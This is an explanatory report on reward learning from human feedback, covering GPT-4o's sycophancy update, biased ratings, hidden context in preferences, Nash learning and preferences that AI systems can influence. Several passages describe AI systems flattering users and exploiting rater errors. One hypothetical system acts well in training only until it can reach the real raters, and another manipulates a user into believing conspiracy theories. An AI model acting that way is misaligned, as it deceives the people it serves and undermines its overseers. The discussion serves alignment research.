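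Feedback from people who use a product is plentiful but has many biases. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that an update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said the signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

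As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores honest criticism 8 and flattery 5, while users' ratings score criticism 5 and flattery 9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the combined score, criticism scores higher, at 7.4 to 5.8. If they make up 50%, flattery scores higher, at 7 to 6.5. Collecting ten times as many ratings would make the 5 and the 9 more precise estimates but leave both results unchanged.

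The checks before release partly shared the bias. Small-scale user tests suggested that people liked the new model, as one would expect if they liked being agreed with. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide the release specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results. OpenAI said only that the thumbs data had likely played a role, and it released several changes together, so the episode doesn't show how much harm that data did.

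### How far a mistake about people spreads

All these corrections depend on a model of the people giving feedback, and that model will be slightly wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that, when raters see only part of what happened, a small enough error in their assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return, provided the correct belief model would leave no ambiguity. However, the constant of proportionality can be large when feedback barely depends on the quantity being inferred.

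The code example shows why. Validity is worth 4 and a vulnerability −10. Suppose evaluators fully register a block's validity but only nine tenths of its vulnerability, so they score it 4 − 9 = −5. A learner that assumes they registered all of it infers that a vulnerability is worth −9, close to the true −10. Now suppose they registered only one tenth, so the score is 3, and the learner assumes they registered two tenths. It infers −5, half the true figure. The learner overestimates what evaluators registered by one tenth in both cases, but the resulting error is five times as large in the second.

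Hong and Bhatia's results on human models, described earlier, also include a disastrous worst case, but under milder assumptions the damage is proportional to the error in the model. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that mild mistakes in the model of behaviour, such as a wrong discount factor, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

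The learner may also see only part of its surroundings. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that must use an imperfect model to estimate the hidden state of its surroundings before it can interpret people's comparisons. Part of the paper's upper bound on the error in the inferred reward shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. The part that comes from the learner's model remains however many comparisons people make, and reducing it takes a better model.

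### The dispute over biased ratings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in point 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of dangers from advanced AI, that errors of this kind could be fatal. Human raters, he writes, make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their ratings therefore includes those errors, so a system that learns to predict the ratings perfectly learns the errors too. If it then maximises the predicted ratings, it will seek out situations in which people's mistakes raise them, and Yudkowsky expects a powerful enough system to kill people in the process.

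The tidy room example supports the first half of this argument. On tidy-looking rooms, a reward model that has learned the 2-point bonus predicts new ratings with an average squared error of 4, all of it from noise. A model that has learned the true values has an average squared error of 8. A developer who chooses the model that better predicts new ratings will therefore choose the biased one.

The claim that biased ratings are deadly is more controversial. In the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic rather than just somewhat wasteful. The other replies that "bias" is a misleading word. An approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations, and a strong optimiser will find them. A commenter gives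 the example that most people, asked how much society should spend to save one child from leukaemia, will say there is no limit. An AI that took this literally would sacrifice everything else.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a reward model can be accurate on familiar cases and badly wrong elsewhere. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, with labels from a known reward function instead of people. For a robot that feeds a patient, the reward model was correct on 97.6% of new comparisons, but the robot trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the reward model was 92.8% accurate, but the robot trained on it succeeded 1% of the time, against 97% for one trained on the true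 reward.

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned that moving the spoon further in that direction was good, so it favoured carrying the food past the mouth and behind the patient's head. This happened because the data lacked examples that distinguished "closer to the mouth" from "further back", not because of human error. More comparisons of the same kind would have helped little.

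The sceptic in the dialogue also objects that training would punish the worst plans. Raters would strongly condemn a robot that forced them into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button, and a robot that heard this often enough might come to care about people's freedom. The reply is that a system that understands its training would avoid such a plan in a simulation, because the real raters outside would rate it poorly. Once the system could reach the real raters, the plan would serve the same goal of high ratings. The sceptic accepts much of this but doubts that anyone can predict so confidently what an advanced system will be like.

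This reply assumes that the system ends up pursuing ratings. The other participant points out that Yudkowsky's point 20 doesn't establish this. Point 20 describes what would happen if a system maximised ratings, and it doesn't rule out a system that learns from labelled examples to pursue what people meant. Turner's view that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal also allows that outcome.

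Commenters on the dialogue also disagree about the mathematics. One points to Kwa and colleagues' analysis, in which strong selection still produces very good outcomes if errors are independent and light-tailed. Another doubts that real errors are like this, because people's mistakes depend on what they are looking at. The tidiness bonus is such a mistake, since the robot can earn it on purpose.

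*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects eight team members' assessments of Yudkowsky's list. One mostly agrees with point 20 but calls it misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit the process's systematic errors. Another agrees with the literal claim but is unsure whether developers can build enough self-correction into the parts of human feedback that matter most. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that science could solve the problem with a century and unlimited retries, so he doesn't claim it is impossible in principle. He worries that the first serious failure of a very powerful system would allow no retry.

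People could see that the GPT-4o update had failed and reverse it within days, but a hidden error message or a frayed cable behind the television may leave users with nothing to complain about. One test of a tool meant to help raters with such cases, based on Xing's formula, is whether it raises $\beta$ on the comparisons that matter. A tool that prompts raters to look behind the television would pass, but one that only lets them answer more questions per hour would not.

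## Whether one stable preference lies behind the reports

So far, this report has assumed that the true reward is a number that a person has but reports inaccurately. A score of 7 for the living room can be wrong only if another number would have been right. Whether anyone has such a number depends on how consistent their preferences are.

### When preferences fit on a scale

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when numbers can represent a person's preferences. Their theorem covers gambles as well as certain outcomes, and Bowling and colleagues restate its four conditions:

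- *Completeness*: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same chance of a third never reverses the preference between them.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

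If all four hold, each outcome has a utility, and the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. Continuity shows what the utility number means. If a spotless room is assigned 10 and a wrecked room 0, and the person is indifferent between having the toys under the sofa and a gamble with a 70% chance of the spotless room and a 30% chance of the wrecked one, then having the toys under the sofa has a utility of 7. The 10 and the 0 are arbitrary, like the fixed points of a temperature scale. Nobody scoring a robot compares outcomes with gambles in this way, so even a careful rater's score of 7 may not correspond to a utility of 7.

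Reasonable goals can violate the conditions. Suppose the person wants the tidiest room possible with at most a 2% risk of breakage. Careful cleaning gives a tidiness of 6 and a 1% risk, and fast cleaning gives 8 and a 4% risk, so the person chooses careful cleaning. If a coin toss decides whether the robot cleans at all, fast cleaning has an acceptable overall risk of 2% and an average tidiness of 4, compared with 3 for careful cleaning. The person therefore switches to fast cleaning, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can violate continuity too.

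Critics attack the completeness condition most. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana has judged them equally good, whereas someone who can't say whether justice matters more than mercy has made no judgement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure life without political freedom. It also cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. Slightly improving one option can distinguish indifference from an inability to compare, because an indifferent person should then prefer the improved option, while a person who can't compare the two may still be unable to choose. A learner that forces a choice will probably get near-random answers in both cases and conclude that the options are equally good.

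*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals whose values are all comparable. A designer can instead use separate rewards, such as one for tidiness and one for safety. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can pick out any set of acceptable deterministic policies, which a single reward often can't. But the robot still has to act when tidiness and safety conflict, and the separate rewards don't determine which it should put first.

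Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing having a goal from pursuing it well. Someone who chooses inconsistently may still have a coherent goal. This is a fair answer to the evidence that people make mistakes, but it assumes that a coherent goal exists, and a learner that sees only the inconsistent choices can't check that assumption.

### From one number to a sum of rewards

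The four conditions give a number for a whole history, such as an entire cleaning session, but reinforcement learning requires a number for each step. A designer could define the reward for a step as the change in utility it causes, but that change may depend on everything that happened before, in which case the learner would need a complete memory to compute it.

For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1. They prove that the five conditions hold exactly when utility has the form

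$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the step followed by the history $h$. When $\gamma$ is 1, for example, and a dull minute of charging must come before either a good session or a bad one, the person must not mind which of the two it delays. The condition also implies that an earlier step can never reverse a preference about what follows.

People often want things that break this rule. Suppose the robot puts a blue or a red cover on each of two armchairs, and the person wants them to match. If the reward depends only on the chair and its cover, blue-blue beats blue-red only if blue earns more than red on the second chair, but red-red beats red-blue only if red earns more than blue there. No such reward function can satisfy both. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to prove that some tasks have no such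 reward. Another of its examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do.

This is a less serious obstacle than incomparable values, because an ordinary reward works if the state includes the colour of the first cover. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a small, fully known environment or reports that none exists. In nearly every setting they tried, some randomly sampled tasks in such environments could not be expressed with a reward function. A person scoring single steps faces the same difficulty, because the right score for a red cover depends on a chair that may no longer be in view.

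### Preferences made on the spot

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argue that people often construct a preference when asked for it, so there may be no existing preference to report. Their best-known evidence comes from pairs of bets, in which one bet offers a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, yet put a higher price on the riskier one.

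People may have a stable order of preference even when the numbers they give change. The students who priced an unpleasant sound support this, since the anchor changed their prices but not their rankings of annoyances. The bets count against it, because there the order itself depends on the question. People might still have a stable order as long as they are always asked to choose. But the students who judged pairs of translations twice agreed with their own earlier choices only moderately. That could be noise around a stable order or a new order each time, and two answers per pair are too few to tell which.

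Even a stable ranking of outcomes would not be enough to determine a true reward. A person who ranks a spotless room first, toys under the sofa second and a wrecked room last could value the middle outcome at 7 or at 2. The difference matters when the robot must decide whether to risk wrecking the room for a chance of making it spotless. A person who has never considered such gambles may not have a preference about them until asked.

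Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people construct preferences, but hold that these preferences are informative because people construct them from reasons and values. In their model, a person evaluates each option by separate standards, such as tidiness and safety, then weighs the standards against each other as far as possible in that context, and then decides. A low score for toys on the rug could come from a dislike of clutter or a fear of tripping. Only the fear of tripping would give the robot a reason to move a loose cable too, and a single score doesn't show which reason the person had.

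### When raters want different things

Suppose five people share the living room, and the robot can leave the toys on the rug, put them in the box or push them under the sofa. Three people find the rug slightly more convenient than the box. The other two are unsteady on their feet and could trip over toys left on the rug.

| Where the toys go | Value to each of the three | Value to each of the two | Average |
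|---|---|---|---|
| On the rug | 6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| In the box | 5 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Under the sofa | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

If everyone answers accurately and compares only the rug and the box, the rug wins 60% of the time. With $\sigma$ at 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives the rug a reward that is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, higher than the box's. It would fit the same difference to one person who slightly prefers the rug and answers wrongly 40% of the time. The model therefore treats two people's fear of falling as noise. Their answers would be the same if the box were worth 100 to them instead of 10.

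Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input. Here it is the rater's identity. They prove that if every pair comes up equally often, the fitted reward ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rate of winning against the others. With the sofa included, the rug wins 60% of its comparisons. The box wins 40% against the rug and 100% against the sofa, which averages 70%. The box now ranks above the rug, although nobody has changed their mind about the two.

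People can also get the result they want by lying about their preferences. If the three people who like the rug claim to prefer the sofa to the box, the box's average falls to 40% and the rug ranks first again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons depend on hidden context, no method can always recover how options rank by average utility, no matter how many comparisons it has. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes. This majority would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave that information out, which seriously harms the minority who need the grants.

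Disagreement does less harm when it behaves like noise. If the differences between people have the same well-behaved distribution for every option and are independent across options, the fitted reward ranks options by their averages. Mistakes can help too. If each of the five made errors according to the Bradley-Terry model with $\sigma$ at 1, the three would choose the rug only 73% of the time and the two almost never would. The rug would then win only 44% of comparisons, so the box would correctly come first. This works only because how often each person errs depends on how strongly they feel.

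Averaging numerical scores would recover the 3.6 and the 7 if everyone used the scale honestly and in the same way. It would also give great influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. And the average is meaningful only if one person's 10 is comparable with another's. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't establish this, since each person's zero and unit are arbitrary.

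### Learning a distribution instead

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a spread of values for each option. In one version, it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi\Big(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\Big).$$

Unlike the uncertainty in a posterior, this spread should stay wide as data accumulates if people want different things.

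They tested the idea on a public dataset of chatbot responses in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The combined data had no labels showing which criterion each rater had used, but the model could still detect the mixture. It attributed 0.89 of the variation in value to the response itself for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two together.

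The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. A version that predicted a range of values for each response did so 32.1% of the time, but this fell to 13.4% when the researchers scored each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. With that scoring, the model was 66.2% accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

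Caution helps avoid responses that one group of raters loves and another finds harmful, because those responses have a wide range. It would steer the robot away from the rug in the living room if the model had learned the ranges correctly. But the impossibility theorem also applies to this method's averages, and a wide range doesn't show who disagrees or whose objection should count.

### Preferences that change

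A person's preferences can change over time. Someone might give toys on the rug a score of 8 while their children are small and 4 once the children have grown up. The average, 6, doesn't match their preference at either time. A learner could track the change by giving older scores less weight, but this works only until the robot's own behaviour starts to cause the changes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person's reward function as something a system's actions can change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first exposure and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later exposure 100. If the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time, it will convert him whenever it has more than two steps. Every score is an accurate report of what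 Bob thinks when he gives it, so removing noise and bias wouldn't stop the system from converting him.

Fixing the target to Bob's initial preferences avoids that incentive but creates another. If Bob already believes the theories when training starts, the best policy keeps showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have grown out of them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either encourages influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations.

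They also point out that the same numbers can describe a welcome change. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with exercise, which someone may hate at first and later be glad of, many people would want the system to persist. The scores alone can't distinguish the two cases. The strawberries and heroin example in Armstrong's exchange with Shah raised the same difficulty, and here it arises even when the learner knows every reward function exactly.

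*Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the objection to any system judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences. By that standard, a system that respects people's choices looks the same as one that gets agreement by shaping what they want.

### What people choose and what they endorse

Preferences can also conflict at a single moment. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) describes a dieter who hides biscuits at the back of a cupboard but sometimes still eats them. A robot that treats each lapse as evidence of what the dieter wants might move the biscuits to the kitchen table.

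Milli analyses this with a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Each item $x$ has a value $c(x)$, which the person endorses on reflection, and a temptation $t(x)$. At the cupboard, the person takes whatever has the highest $c + t$. Beforehand, they value a cupboard with contents $A$ at

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[c(x) + t(x)] - \max_{x \in A}\, t(x).$$

Suppose fruit has a value of 5 and no temptation, while biscuits have a value of 2 and a temptation of 6. With both in the cupboard, the person eats the biscuits, because their value and temptation add up to 8, compared with 5 for the fruit. Subtracting the biscuits' temptation makes the cupboard worth 8 − 6 = 2. With only fruit, it is worth 5, so the person would rather not have biscuits in the house. If the biscuits' temptation were only 2, the person would eat the fruit, but the cupboard would be worth 5 − 2 = 3, because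 resisting takes effort.

The person's eating choices reveal only the order of $c + t$. Someone who valued biscuits at 8 and felt no temptation would eat the same things. Milli proves that however many such choices a learner sees, they fit two people with opposite reflective preferences. But if the learner asks which of two cupboards the person would rather have, it can recover the preferences over all possible cupboards from a manageable number of answers. This method requires people to foresee their own lapses, which not everyone does.

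Social media companies face this problem on a large scale, because they learn what users want mostly from clicks, replies and viewing time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models users with inconsistent preferences and shows that such users can spend long sessions on a platform and get very little from it. In the model, changes to the platform can steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit.

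Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, compared engagement with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. The users then judged both sets in random order. The algorithm's posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other political side. In earlier experiments at Twitter, the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but the users in this study did not prefer the political posts it selected.

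Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts they already agreed with. Survey answers are reports too, and people may say they want worthier reading than they would be glad to have. The audit shows that the two kinds of report differ, but concluding that the survey is closer to the truth requires a further judgement.

Milli's thesis makes that judgement explicit in a system tested on millions of Twitter users. It treats value to the user as a hidden yes-or-no variable and all behaviour as evidence about it, much as in the evidential reading. The model uses "See less often" as an anchor, assuming that someone who clicks it on a post almost certainly didn't value that post. This anchor, together with assumptions about how the behaviours depend on each other, makes it possible to estimate from the data how much evidence every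 other behaviour provides. A retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger than a click. The anchor serves the same purpose as the few trusted labels in CleanRM, and it largely determines what "value" means. For example, a user who enjoys posts they later regret will rarely click "See less often" on them, so the anchor will rarely mark those posts as not valued.

### Doing without a single reward

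*Nash learning* drops the assumption that each option has a score of its own. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model that takes two responses and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

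This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, in a game where two policies compete for people's approval. In training, the language model competes against a blend of its current and original versions, and the predicted preference is the reward.

The method can handle cycles, such as those that may lie behind the votes in Chatbot Arena. In an example adapted from Munos and colleagues, 30% of people prefer room 2 to room 1, 35% prefer room 1 to room 3, and 35% prefer room 3 to room 2, and everyone is otherwise indifferent. Room 2 then wins 65% of choices against room 1, room 1 wins 67.5% against room 3, and room 3 wins 67.5% against room 2. A fitted reward puts room 1 slightly ahead, so a robot that maximises it always produces room 1. The Nash policy produces rooms 1 and 2 35% of the time each and room 3 30% of the time. If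 the first group grew to slightly more than a third, the reward-maximising robot would switch entirely to room 2, while the Nash policy would barely change.

Nash learning doesn't help the two people who are unsteady on their feet. The rug beats both the box and the sofa by 60% to 40%, so the Nash policy always leaves the toys on the rug. Nash learning improves on Borda count because adding or removing the sofa doesn't affect the result, but neither method accounts for how strongly people feel.

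Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward as the target for a narrow task, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. For a general assistant that works with someone for years, they argue that the target should instead be norms for its role, negotiated by the people affected. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what the person wants, leave hard choices to them, let their values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others.

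On this view, much of RLHF already treats labels as evidence of how well a response meets a standard, though it is described differently. Developers usually ask labellers whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally like it. Interpreting the labels this way doesn't require assuming that anyone has a reward function in their head.

People may not agree on the norms either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers can use norms people *would* agree on, that people can often run separate systems when nobody else bears the consequences, and that agreeing on a few principles is easier than agreeing on a scale for ranking every outcome. The last reply seems right for the living room. Five people who can't agree on how many points a clear rug is worth might quickly accept a rule against leaving toys where someone could trip. But someone still has to judge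 whether a particular toy is in the way. Those judgements can be noisy, anchored or poorly informed, like any other score, so a learner would still need a model of how people make them.
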